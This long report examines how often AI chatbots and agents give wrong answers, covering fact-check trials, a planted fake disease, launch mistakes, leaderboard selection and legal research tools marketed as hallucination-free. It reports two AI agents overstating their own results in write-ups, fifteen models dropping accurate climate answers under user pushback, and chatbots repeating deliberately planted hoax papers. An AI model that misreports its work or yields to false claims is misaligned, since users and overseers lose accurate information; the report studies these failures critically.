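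The 39 entries on Full Fact's list, 33 from before publication and six from after, can't be converted into an error rate without the number of questions asked. 39 isn't the number of wrong answers either, because a single entry can cover several chatbots. A fake image of the Earth from the Artemis II space mission is one entry, although four models treated it as real. The list does allow a rough comparison between the chatbots. Grok appears in 23 of the 33 earlier entries, ChatGPT in nine, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest Gemini model in the trial, in seven.

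The questions were also unusual, because Full Fact picks claims that are spreading and doubtful, and it asked about them when there was often no reliable report for a chatbot to find. In 27 of the 33 earlier entries, the claim was about a picture or video. The trial therefore shows that chatbots make such mistakes on fresh rumours, but it doesn't measure how often they are wrong about news in general.

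OpenAI and Google objected to the method. Full Fact used the companies' interfaces for software developers, and OpenAI pointed out that consumers have a different version of ChatGPT. It added that the questions contained links to social media posts instead of the images, which may have left the chatbot with little to examine. Google said that the Gemini models were out of date and that when it entered the same claims on the Gemini website, "they were consistently debunked".

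The objections about the interface and the links are reasonable, and both could have made the chatbots look worse. Google's retest is less persuasive because the company ran it after Full Fact got in touch, when the fact checks were already online. Full Fact had already found that chatbots often corrected themselves once they could cite its article, including all those that had accepted the Ryanair picture. A reader who asks on the day a rumour appears has no such article to rely on.

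Corrections did not always work. Grok had invented a remark by Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, about the United Kingdom losing its moral compass. After the fact check appeared, Grok dropped the remark but said that Mamdani was not the mayor. Two Gemini models still identified the fake picture of the Earth as real.

### An invented disease

A chatbot can also repeat a falsehood because someone planted it. In 2024 a team led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström of the University of Gothenburg invented bixonimania, a disease in which blue light from screens supposedly causes sore eyes and dark skin around them. The team described it in blog posts and two preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review.

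The researchers made the hoax easy to spot for anyone who read the papers to the end. They gave the invented eye disease a name ending in "-mania", a psychiatric suffix that no eye disease would have. The lead author's university and the city it was in were both fictional. The acknowledgements included thanks to a professor at Starfleet Academy for the use of her laboratory on the USS Enterprise, and the stated funders included the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation.

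Several chatbots nevertheless presented the invented disease bixonimania as real. Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Gemini attributed it to blue light. By 2026 some chatbots suggested the diagnosis to users who had only described the symptoms. The hoax also misled people. A paper in the medical journal *Cureus* cited one of the hoax preprints, and the journal retracted the paper in March 2026. After *Nature* reported on the experiment in April, several chatbots began to give correct answers.

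The experiment didn't produce an error rate, but it shows a weakness that AA-Omniscience can't measure. AA-Omniscience takes its questions from authoritative publications, and a model that fails on them usually lacks the fact. A chatbot that described bixonimania had retrieved papers that existed or learned of them in training, so it would have given genuine links if asked for its sources. Good calibration on ordinary facts might not have helped either, since most diseases with two papers about them are real. To avoid the error, the chatbot would have had to assess whether the papers were credible.

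### Models that give way

In November 2026, a study backed by UNESCO and University College London found that 15 AI models all gave up accurate answers about the climate after users pushed back, according to IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims* (2026). Accuracy on policy analysis fell to 33.8%.

"All 15" is a share of models, not of answers or conversations. A model that gives way to only one challenge in twenty has a 99% chance of doing so at least once in a hundred challenges. The finding therefore fits both a model that rarely gives way and one that almost always does, and the difference matters to somebody who pushes back once. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that models differ widely in how readily they agree with users.

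The 33.8% figure measures accuracy, which is closer to what a user wants to know. But it is harder to judge whether an analysis of climate policy is accurate than whether a date is right, so the result depends more on the people or programs that grade the answers.

### Agents' reports on their own work

Models increasingly work as agents, which carry out a long task by themselves and then report on it, and the user may read only the report. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. The models ran experiments costing thousands of dollars. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, but both models overstated their results in their write-ups.

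These write-ups are harder to check than a date. Checking a claimed gain means inspecting the code and experiment records, and perhaps rerunning some of the experiments. Epoch AI could compare the claims with a method whose value it already knew, but most users of an agent can't do that. Testing two models on one task doesn't show how common such overstatement is. Two newer models came closer to the human result, but they already had information about the method.

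*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its own office, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. Epoch AI judged the quality of the work, not whether the models described it honestly, but a user who expects finished work may overlook the shortcomings if the model's report is well written.

Models do much better on some problems that are just as difficult for people. In *TheoPhysEval* (October 2026), Chandra and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra 50 unpublished calculations from theoretical physics research. A typical one would take a world expert up to about a day. The model got 49 of the final answers right, for less than $3 each on average. The sample is small enough that the model's true error rate on such calculations could be as high as about 10%, but a physicist would still have good reason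 to take its answers seriously.

One likely explanation for the contrast is the type of task. Each calculation had a definite answer, and developers can reward correct results on such problems, whereas an open-ended research project has no set answer to check against. Neither group tested this explanation, and the tasks also differed in other ways, including length.

### When the answer key is wrong

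Chandra and colleagues at first marked several of GPT-6 Astra's physics answers wrong because the answers disagreed with the human solutions, but the errors turned out to be in the human solutions. If the researchers had trusted their answer key, they would have counted correct answers as hallucinations.

Large tests contain similar mistakes. When Artificial Analysis (2026) revised AA-Omniscience in October 2026, it rewrote ambiguous or incorrect questions and removed easy ones. Physicists also revised the questions they had written for CritPt, another test in the company's ranking.

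Mistakes in the answer key matter more as models improve. Suppose a model answers 50 out of 100 questions and two of its answers don't match the answer key, roughly the result for Gemini 4 Argon. If the key is wrong on one of those two questions, the model made half as many errors as reported. For a model with 49 wrong answers, one mistake in the key would make almost no difference. A mistake in the key can also hide an error if the model has learned the same mistake from the same source.

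Different versions of a test can also give very different results for the same model. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) put that model's hallucination rate at 15% in September 2026. A month later, on revised questions, it was 4%, while GPT-6 Astra's rate only fell from 51% to 50%. Google may also have adjusted its model. Hallucination rates are therefore best compared within the same version of a test.

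### What has improved

The original version of AA-Omniscience gives a reasonable picture of progress up to September 2026. When Jackson and colleagues introduced it in late 2025, only three of the 36 models they tested gave more right answers than wrong ones. GPT-5, which tied for the highest accuracy, got 39% of the questions right and had a hallucination rate of 81%, so about 56% of the answers it gave were wrong. In spring 2026 the most accurate model was GPT-5.5, which had an accuracy of 57% and a hallucination rate of 86%, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently*. About 39% of the answers it gave were wrong. Claude Fable 5.1, the most accurate model in early September, got about 26% of its answers wrong.

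The most accurate model's share of wrong answers fell by more than half in under a year, but its hallucination rate fell only from 81% to 73%. Most of the improvement came from greater knowledge, and the models still usually guessed when they lacked the answer. Claude Fable 5.2 has since reached 13% on the revised version of the test.

Google reduced errors mainly by having its models abstain. On the original version of the test, Gemini 4 Argon's accuracy was 5 points lower than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's, but the hallucination rate fell from 50% to 15%. This cut the share of wrong answers from about 29% to 13%. Gemini 4 Carbon then regained the lost accuracy, scoring 10 points higher than Argon on the revised test, while its hallucination rate rose to only 11%. So a developer can train a model to abstain when it lacks an answer and still keep most of its knowledge, which supports Kalai and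 colleagues' view that guessing is not inevitable.

Comparisons with 2023 are less exact because researchers used different tests then. Invented references and sycophantic answers seem to have become rarer, at least with the best models. But nobody has asked chatbots the same everyday questions every year since 2023, so there is no good estimate of how much the error rate in ordinary use has fallen.

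### Why readers may check less

A more accurate chatbot can leave its users believing just as many wrong answers, because they may check its answers less often. Axios raises the possibility that people will stop checking altogether once AI is accurate often enough. Suppose a chatbot gets 20 answers in 100 wrong, and its users check 80% of the answers and catch every error in the ones they check. They miss four wrong answers. If a better chatbot gets only five wrong but its users check 20% of the answers, they still miss four.

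Checking an answer takes the same time whether or not it is wrong. In a hypothetical set of 100 answers with 20 errors, a reader would find one error for every five checks on average. With only five errors, it would take 20 checks to find one, and many people would reasonably decide that the effort isn't worth it.

Dan Klein, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-founded an AI company, told Axios that the decline in hallucinations does not reassure him, because developers optimise for speed, user satisfaction and finished tasks, which are not the same as truth. He is making an argument rather than reporting a measurement, and the fall in wrong answers since 2025 shows that developers can improve accuracy too. To learn whether users are better off, researchers would have to follow the same people as their chatbots improve and count the false answers they believe.

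## Product launches and announcements that were not checked

Several well-known launches publicised AI output with mistakes that outsiders found within hours or days, although checking a single fact in an advertisement might take a company only a few minutes. One reason is that the company pays for checking but bears only part of the harm from an error. Companies also select the outputs that make the best publicity, and these can be wrong far more often than the rest.

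### When checking pays

Suppose a company wants to use a chatbot's answer in an advertisement. Checking it would cost c, including the cost of any delay. The answer has a probability p of being wrong, outsiders have a probability q of exposing an error, and exposure would cost the company L. If the check catches every error and the company can replace a wrong answer with an equally good one, checking pays only when

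c < p × q × L

If p is 5%, q is 20% and L is $1 million, the right-hand side is $10,000. The company gains from a check that costs $2,000, but not from one that costs $50,000 because it delays the launch.

The formula leaves out harm to the public unless the company pays for it. If the error would cost the people who believed it $5 million in total, a 5% chance of that loss is an expected loss of $250,000. The $50,000 delay would then be worthwhile for the public but not for the company.

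Sometimes the output is itself the news, such as a solution to a famous problem, and the company has nothing as good to put in its place. Let G be the value of the publicity, which the company keeps even if someone exposes the error later. Checking then pays only when

c < p × (q × L − G)

In the same example, q × L is $200,000. If G is $300,000, the company is better off not checking, even when checking is free.

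People don't always follow their incentives. Staff who find an answer plausible may greatly underestimate p, for the same reasons other readers do. An employee who posts about a result may also gain attention personally while the employer bears most of the loss.

### How selection multiplies errors

Even if a model is usually right, most of the outputs a promoter publicises can be wrong if the promoter picks those that look like breakthroughs. Suppose a model produces 10,000 outputs, of which 500, or 5%, are wrong. If 100 of the wrong outputs and 95 of the 9,500 right ones look like breakthroughs, the promoter will publicise 195 outputs, and 51% of them will be wrong.

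Wrong outputs stand out more often in this example because real breakthroughs are rare, while nothing limits how impressive a false claim can be. The invented finding that poetry boosts memory by 27% would have made a better headline than anything in Illingworth and Jack's paper. The promoter may mislead readers even if they believe every claim.

The table changes one thing at a time, again with invented numbers.

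| Situation | Right outputs publicised | Wrong outputs publicised | Share of publicity that is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 95 | 100 | 51% |
| Half as many errors overall | 98 | 50 | 34% |
| Ten times as many real breakthroughs | 950 | 100 | 10% |
| A check that catches 90% of errors | 95 | 10 | 10% |

If the model makes half as many errors, a third of the announcements are still wrong. Checking works much better, and the promoter has to check only the 195 candidates, not all 10,000 outputs. If the model makes more real discoveries, a smaller share of the announcements is false, even if the promoter is as careless as before. But there are still 100 false announcements, and readers still can't tell which ones they are.

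### Press releases and leaderboards

Publicity often overstated the evidence even before people used language models to research or write it. In a 2014 study in the *BMJ*, Petroc Sumner and colleagues compared 462 press releases on health research from 20 leading British universities with the journal papers behind them and with 668 news stories. They found that 40% of the press releases exaggerated advice, 33% exaggerated causal claims, and 36% exaggerated what animal research showed about humans. When a press release exaggerated a causal claim, 81% of the news stories did too, compared with 18% when it didn't.

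The universities seem to have gained little from exaggerating. Sumner and colleagues found little evidence that exaggerated press releases received more coverage. In a later trial with 312 press releases, Adams and colleagues (2019) asked press officers to match some of the claims to the strength of the evidence, and news coverage did not fall. So G, the value of the exaggeration in the formula, may have been close to zero. But these were universities announcing health research, and an AI company may have more to gain by attracting users and investors.

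Leaderboards are a clearer case of selection because the scores are public. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that a few large companies could test many private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and publish only the score they liked. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4 in April 2025.

Even if all 27 versions were equally good, their scores would differ by chance. If each score had a standard deviation of about 10 points, the highest would be about 20 points above the models' true level on average. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model, and the copies' scores differed by 17 points.

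The site's operators replied that they had announced their policy on testing unreleased models in March 2024 and that any developer could submit several versions. They also said private tests help developers learn which version people prefer. This is a fair defence of the testing itself, since choosing the better of two versions improves a product. But the winning score still includes some luck unless the operators replace it with one based on new votes. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticised, so they weren't neutral either.

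Another problem with Meta's launch was that the company advertised Llama 4 Maverick with the Arena score of an "experimental" version tuned for conversation, which ranked second. The publicly downloadable version later ranked 32nd. New votes on the experimental version couldn't have fixed this mismatch. Arena's operators said Meta's interpretation of their policy did not match what they expected, and they changed the policy.

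### Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing

On 6 February 2023 Google announced Bard, its first public rival to ChatGPT. In an animated advertisement, a user asked which discoveries by the James Webb Space Telescope would interest a nine-year-old. Bard answered that the telescope had taken "the very first pictures of a planet outside of our own solar system". Astronomers had taken the first such picture in 2004 with the Very Large Telescope in Chile, 17 years before the Webb telescope launched.

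In September 2022, NASA announced that the Webb telescope had taken its first direct image of a planet outside the solar system, and Bard may have turned "its first" into "the first". Astronomers pointed out the error on Twitter, and Reuters reported it on 8 February, shortly before Google presented its AI plans at an event in Paris. Shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, closed almost 8% lower that day, cutting its market value by about $100 billion.

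The error can't account for all of that fall, because the Paris event also disappointed investors and Microsoft had presented its own AI search engine the day before. But suppose the error caused only 1% of the fall, or $1 billion, and a check would have cost $100 in staff time. Google would have gained from checking if the chance of an exposed error was more than one in ten million. Google therefore had an incentive to check, so carelessness is a better explanation than calculation. Afterwards Google said the episode showed the importance of "a rigorous testing process".

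Microsoft's demonstration on 7 February also contained errors, which took longer to become public. In it, the new version of the Bing search engine summarised a financial report from the clothing company Gap. Bing gave Gap's adjusted operating margin as 5.9%, a number that does not appear in the report. The actual margin was 4.6% before adjustments and 3.9% after them. Bing also labelled Gap's gross margin of 37.4% as adjusted, when the adjusted figure was 38.7%.

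Dmitri Brereton, a software engineer, published these and other errors on his blog on 13 February, six days after the demonstration. News outlets then repeated his findings, and Microsoft replied that it expected mistakes during the preview period. Microsoft's market value did not fall by a comparable amount. Bing's errors were arguably worse for users, who might invest based on a wrong profit margin, but they were harder to spot. A reader had to open Gap's report and understand the difference between two kinds of margin, whereas any astronomer could correct Bard's error from memory. The formula includes the chance and cost of exposure but not the seriousness of the error, so a company has less reason to check for a serious mistake if it's obscure.

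### A cheese statistic and a bar chart

For the Super Bowl in February 2025, Google made an advertisement for every American state, each featuring a local small business. In the Wisconsin advertisement, a cheese seller used Gemini to write a product description with the claim that gouda accounts for "50 to 60 percent of the world's cheese consumption". Nate Hake, a travel blogger, challenged the figure on X about a week before the game. Andrew Novakovic, an agricultural economist at Cornell, told The Verge that gouda was probably the most common single variety in world trade but almost certainly not the most widely consumed.

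Jerry Dischler, a Google executive, replied to Hake that the figure was not a hallucination, because several websites gave it. That may explain where the number came from, but it doesn't make it true. Google then removed the figure from the advertisement before the game, and the error led to little more than a new edit and some embarrassing headlines.

The Verge later found the same description, including the figure, on an archived page of the cheese seller's website from August 2020, more than three years before Gemini existed. The advertisement had therefore presented older text as Gemini's work, and could have misled viewers about what the product had written as well as about cheese. Fact-checking the statistic would have revealed only the error about cheese.

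OpenAI launched GPT-5 in a livestream on 7 August 2025 with charts whose bars did not match their numbers. On the software test SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 scored 52.8% without extended reasoning and OpenAI's older model o3 scored 69.1%, but GPT-5 had the taller bar. GPT-4o's bar, for a score of 30.8%, was as tall as o3's. In another chart, which showed how often the models deceived users during coding tasks, GPT-5's bar for 50.0% was shorter than o3's bar for 47.4%.

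Viewers noticed at once, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the charts "a mega chart screwup" the same day. The charts in the written announcement were correct and gave GPT-5's deception rate as 16.5%. The bars in both faulty charts made GPT-5 look better, but the wrong deception rate made it look about three times as deceptive as OpenAI had measured. This pattern fits a rushed job better than a plan to mislead. The charts were also unusually easy to check because viewers only had to compare the height of a bar with the number above it.

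### Ten Erdős problems

In October 2025, people made a false claim about GPT-5 output that was itself sound. Researchers had used the model to look for solutions to Erdős problems, hard questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, the mathematician Mark Sellke posted that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open" and made partial progress on eleven others. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, then wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems that had all been open for decades.

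Thomas Bloom, who keeps the list on his website about Erdős problems, called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation" (Fortune, 2025). GPT-5 had found published papers that solved the problems, which Bloom had not known about. On his website, "open" means only that he doesn't know of a solution. Sellke was therefore accurate in saying the problems were "listed as open", but Weil's claim that they were "previously unsolved" was false.

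Demis Hassabis, head of the rival laboratory Google DeepMind, called the episode "embarrassing". The Decoder reported that the researchers admitted the mistake and deleted most of the posts. Its report also contained a plausible error, saying that Bloom had complained of a "misinterpretation", a milder word than the one he used.

An accurate announcement would still have been good publicity. GPT-5 had found published solutions that Bloom, who keeps the list, had missed, which is useful to mathematicians who might otherwise spend months on a solved problem. But a model that searches papers well is less exciting than one that solves problems nobody else could. Weil could have asked Bloom what "open" meant before posting, which would have taken a message and perhaps a day's wait.

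### A release of 722 mathematics manuscripts

A year later OpenAI announced real solutions, but too many for outsiders to check quickly. On 6 October 2026 it posted 722 manuscripts reporting progress on 372 open problems in geometry, computer science, algebra and other subjects. An unreleased model had produced the results. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of them less than 24 hours later. A sign error, such as a plus in place of a minus, had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on.

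One of the withdrawn manuscripts was about "Weil classes on split abelian eightfolds", a topic in algebraic geometry. A casual reader could not have noticed a wrong sign in it, and even most mathematicians would have needed a specialist's help.

OpenAI revised 14 other manuscripts, according to 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. The changes included repairing proofs, correcting statements, clarifying assumptions and fixing an outdated citation. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes repairs on this scale as normal in frontier mathematics.

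The three withdrawals make up 0.4% of the manuscripts, and the withdrawals and revisions together make up 2.4%. Neither figure is an error rate, because readers had only had a day or two to look for mistakes, and some of the revisions didn't correct mathematical errors. The withdrawals give a minimum for the number of manuscripts with a serious fault.

OpenAI had taken some precautions, according to *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, its announcement of the release. It had consulted an advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and set up a procedure for revising papers. The announcement did not warn readers that some of the results might be wrong, although OpenAI knew how hard such proofs are to check. In February, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), which presented an earlier model's attempts at ten research problems, had described correctness as "hard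 to establish without expert review".

Writing the manuscripts was cheap by comparison. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Verge, counts 300 results with computer-checked proofs, or about 42% of the manuscripts then online. That left about 420 without them. If an expert needed a week for each, checking them would take almost nine working years, and most of the work would be done by experts OpenAI doesn't employ. In terms of the formula, OpenAI could reduce its own checking cost by leaving the work to them.

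A group of professional mathematicians that campaigns to protect mathematics from AI argued that publishing more than 700 documents at once was a display of power, not scholarship. It urged colleagues to stop working with OpenAI. Terence Tao, one of the world's best-known mathematicians, shared the group's statement. OpenAI replied that it welcomed scrutiny, that it corrected errors promptly and that it withdrew papers it couldn't repair.

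### How many problems the model tried

The size of the release also raises the question of how the results were selected. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* had announced a smaller set in the summer and described it as "a selection of ten results". The software developer Simon Willison (2026) noted on his blog that the company reported spending less than $2,000 on each problem but did not report how many other problems it had spent that much on without success.

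In October OpenAI did publish the number of attempts. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026) reported that the model had tried about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on about 9% of them. Leech and colleagues point out that this was well below the 45% success rate in an earlier OpenAI announcement, but they still call the result "insanely impressive". Mathematicians deciding whether to try the model on a new problem now have a better idea of what to expect.

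Selecting the apparent successes risks including false solutions. If 1% of the roughly 3,600 failures had looked like successes and got into the release, it would contain about 36 false solutions, almost a tenth of the total. This risk is lower for the proofs in which a computer checked every step. But a correct proof can still answer the wrong question, and four days after the release, Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the statements given to the computer matched the original problems. For the other results, the share of false solutions depends on how well OpenAI filtered the attempts, which is hard to judge from the first day's withdrawals.

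### Quick corrections

Withdrawing a paper after a day is much better than leaving it in place. Steen, Casadevall and Fang found in a 2013 study of 2,047 retracted biomedical papers that journals took about 33 months on average to retract them. OpenAI attached an explanation of the fault to each withdrawn manuscript, so other researchers could see which argument had failed and avoid building on it.

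Publishing early can also be an easy way to check a result, if it reaches people who know the subject. Neither Bloom, who corrected Weil, nor the astronomers who corrected Bard needed to do new research. A company that kept every result secret until it was certain would also delay the correct ones, and most of the 722 manuscripts remained after the first withdrawals.

Leaving outside experts to find errors works only if the company presents its results as open to correction and readers hear about the corrections. A mathematician who downloads a manuscript can look up its revision history, but someone who saw Weil's post before he deleted it might never have seen Bloom's reply. Outside experts also have limited time, and when they find an error, they save the company from paying to find it.

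### How critics select

Critics also choose what to publicise. Suppose 20 of the 500 wrong outputs in the earlier example are funny enough to share. A critic who shares only those 20 makes the model look as if it is always wrong, although 95% of its outputs are right.

*Gluing Pizza, Eating Rocks, and Counting Rs in Strawberry* (Sarkar, 2025) discusses the best-known wrong answers from AI, such as advice to glue cheese to a pizza or to eat one small rock a day. Sarkar argues that most people who repeat these questions already know the answer and want the chatbot to get it wrong so that they can share the result. Media outlets gain readers from such answers and individuals gain followers, much as a company gains from an apparent breakthrough.

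According to Sarkar, the joke depends on an imagined user who would take the advice seriously. He suspects that "probably zero" of the people who repeated the rock question needed to know how many rocks to eat. His essay has no survey to support this, and he accepts that a subtler wrong answer could mislead people who want the information. He advises researchers not to use the absurd answers as evidence of real failures, because this can make genuine risks easier to dismiss.

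His argument also implies that shared examples are a poor guide to AI errors. People share answers that are obviously absurd, but they have no reason to share a plausible falsehood, because it looks ordinary. The experiments on readers suggest that people often fail to recognise AI errors, though those who have seen only the answers about pizza and rocks may conclude that they would.

Commentators can also draw too much from a single failure. After the Erdős posts, Olson (2025) wrote in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check* that the company's path to superintelligent machines was "looking ever fuzzier". Although the posts were good evidence of how OpenAI staff checked their announcements, they were poor evidence of what its models would be able to do. In May 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated disproof of the Erdős unit-distance conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry.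 According to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, by September a newer model had resolved the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem and more than 100 other long-standing problems.

These results don't make Weil's post any sounder, but a reader who responded to it by dismissing every announcement of an AI proof would have been wrong about some of the most important ones. A more useful response would have been to ask questions such as whether the problem was really unsolved and whether anyone had checked the proof.

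### Errors nobody reports

A list of exposed errors can't show how often unchecked claims are wrong, because its length also depends on how many claims were made and how many of the errors somebody noticed. If reporters find six errors in 600 launch claims, perhaps 1% of the claims were wrong and reporters caught every error, or perhaps 10% were wrong and reporters missed 54 of the 60 errors.

Famous cases also make discovery look faster than it is, because the record includes errors that viewers spotted during a livestream but not yet those that will take ten years to find. The gouda figure had been on the cheese seller's website for more than four years before Google put it in an advertisement, and a critic then challenged it within days. Most AI output gets about as much attention as that website did, so its errors may last much longer than errors at a product launch.

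Unchecked claims that turn out to be right are even less likely to be recorded, because newspapers don't usually report that a chatbot gave the correct operating margin in a demonstration. To estimate how often unchecked claims are right, researchers would have to check every factual statement in a random sample of announcements. A claim about a whole product, such as that a legal research tool is "hallucination-free", is easier to study because outsiders can test the product with new questions and count the errors.

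## Advertised accuracy, and what tests and regulators found

In 2023 and 2024, leading American legal research companies advertised AI tools as free or nearly free of hallucinations. When Stanford researchers tested three of these tools in spring 2024, between a sixth and a third of the answers contained a false statement or a citation that didn't support the point. The tools have improved since, and most of the companies have dropped or softened their promises. Regulators have acted against a few other companies that advertised accuracy without adequate evidence, but the penalties have often been light.

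### What the companies promised

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the owner of Westlaw, have long dominated the sale of legal research databases to American lawyers. LexisNexis launched its chatbot Lexis+ AI in October 2023, promising "linked hallucination-free legal citations". Casetext, which Thomson Reuters bought that year, wrote that its assistant CoCounsel "does not make up facts". Thomson Reuters wrote of its Westlaw tool, "We avoid [hallucinations] by relying on the trusted content within Westlaw". All three companies' tools retrieved material from the companies' own legal databases, and a Thomson Reuters executive said in February 2024 that retrieval reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero".

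In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) point out that the companies published no test results to support these claims and often left "hallucination" undefined. One Thomson Reuters executive seemed to use the word only for invented cases, statutes and regulations. Another defined hallucinations as "responses that sound plausible but are completely false". Misdescribing a real case counts as a hallucination under the second definition but not the first, so a lawyer could not tell from the advertising which errors the company claimed to have prevented.

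### Real cases and wrong answers

A lawyer who sees a citation expects the case to exist and to support the statement beside it. LexisNexis promised only that the case exists. Its product manager wrote that "our promise is not perfection" and that the promise covered linked citations. Software can make sure every link opens a document in the company's database, but a working link doesn't make the answer right.

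For example, one answer the researchers got from Lexis+ AI was that police in California may make a limited search of a car when the driver can't produce identification. The answer relied on a decision called *Arturo D.* and cited *People v. Lopez* in support. *Lopez* is a real case, but in it the court overturned *Arturo D.* A defence lawyer who trusted the answer could have given up a winning argument that *Lopez* supports.

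The researchers also asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by a fictional judge, Luther A. Wilgarten. It offered *Luther v. Locke*, a real case that a different judge had decided. Magesh and colleagues observe that a tool whose every answer cited *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 ruling against school segregation, would also be "hallucination-free" in this narrow sense.

Stanford's AI institute, HAI, suggests that real but misused sources may be "even more pernicious" than invented cases. A lawyer has to read the source to catch the error, just as a reader has to check the original paper to catch the overclaims that Illingworth found in research summaries.

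### The Stanford test

Magesh and colleagues assembled 202 legal questions and registered them publicly before running the test, so they could not keep only the questions the tools got wrong. Eighty were general research questions, including some from practice bar exams. Seventy concerned recent changes in the law or differences between courts. Thirty were about simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The other 22 had a false premise. One was a request for a case showing that a pedestrian could be charged with theft for absorbing sunlight that would otherwise have reached solar panels.

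The researchers put the questions to Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, a Thomson Reuters tool that searches guidance written by the company's lawyers. They graded the answers by hand in three categories:

- An accurate answer was true and relevant, and its sources supported it.
- An incomplete answer declined or missed the question, or made true statements without citing sources.
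- A hallucinated answer contained any false information or cited a source for something it did not support.

Another grader independently marked 48 of the answers and agreed with the original category 85% of the time. The last column of the table leaves out incomplete answers.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, among complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
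| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | about 18% | about half |

Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated about as often as Lexis+ AI overall, but mainly because it gave so few complete answers. All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4, which the researchers tested without access to a legal database. Retrieval seemed to help, though much less than "nearly zero" suggests.

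Some of Westlaw's errors would have been obvious to a lawyer. For example, it said that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed a US Supreme Court decision on federal law, which no state court can do. A lawyer would have had to read the case to catch others, such as when it gave the opposite of the Supreme Court's decision in *Robers v. United States*, a case about repaying victims of mortgage fraud.

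Answer length may explain roughly half of the difference in hallucination rates between the tools. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's 219, and a single error was enough for an answer to count as hallucinated. If Lexis+ AI had written 350-word answers with the same number of errors per word, about 26% of them would have contained an error. But a longer answer with more errors also takes a lawyer longer to check.

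The questions were not a random sample of what lawyers ask, and with 202 questions, chance could move each rate by about five or six percentage points in either direction. Accuracy was highest on the questions with a false premise, so trick questions did not cause the poor results.

### The companies' objections and newer tests

The first version of the study, in May 2024, covered Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI because the researchers could not get access to Westlaw's tool. Thomson Reuters reasonably objected that they had tested the wrong product for general legal research. It then gave the researchers access to the Westlaw tool, which hallucinated almost twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI.

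Thomson Reuters also said its own tests showed about 90% accuracy on the kinds of questions customers ask, and LexisNexis said its data pointed to a much lower hallucination rate than the study found. Customers' questions may well be easier than the researchers', but outsiders couldn't check the companies' figures without seeing the questions, answers and marking rules.

The Stanford rates are for products from early 2024, and later tests better reflect what legal AI can do. In a trial published in 2025, Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues had 127 law students complete legal tasks without AI, with OpenAI's o1-preview, or with Vincent AI, a legal tool that uses retrieval. Work done with Vincent AI contained about as many hallucinations as work done without AI, while work done with o1-preview contained more.

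In October 2025 the testing company Vals AI compared lawyers with ChatGPT and three legal products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, on about 200 research questions. The AI products scored 74–78% overall and the lawyers 69%. The score can't be converted into a hallucination rate because it combined accuracy with the quality of sources and whether an answer was suitable to send to a client. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters did not take part, so the results don't update the figures for their tools.

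Lawyers make mistakes too, so a tool that sometimes hallucinates can still be worth buying if it makes fewer errors than the person who would otherwise do the work. But a company that advertises its tool as "hallucination-free" has promised more than an improvement on human accuracy.

### How the advertising changed

In 2026, Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, compared legal tech vendors' current web pages with archived copies for LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors*. He found that several companies had promised hallucination-free products and later backed away from the claim, as he had suspected, but that the main vendors had been more cautious than he expected.

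| Company | Earlier claim | What Charlotin found later |
|---|---|---|
| LexisNexis | Headline promising "Hallucination-Free Linked Legal Citations" | "Trustworthy" has replaced "Hallucination-Free" |
| Thomson Reuters | "We avoid [hallucinations]" | Promises to reduce hallucinations, with advice to verify everything |
| vLex, maker of Vincent AI | Trusted data ensures "only real cases and materials are referenced" | "Trust but verify" |
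| CourtAid | Eliminates the potential for hallucination | The old post is still online, but the company seems not to have repeated the claim |
| UnlikelyAI | "Hallucination-free", the first claim on its home page in mid-2025 | The phrase has gone, but the company still implies it |
| Harvey | Little evidence of any such promise | Published its hallucination rate and a benchmark in 2024 |

LexisNexis also deleted the paragraph containing its original promise, although the phrase remained in the page's web address and in the Australian version of the post. Thomson Reuters had been inconsistent from the start, promising to avoid hallucinations in the same article that told lawyers to check the sources and treat the results as a starting point. Charlotin found nothing to criticise in the marketing of Legora, another legal AI company, but the archive contained few usable copies of its pages.

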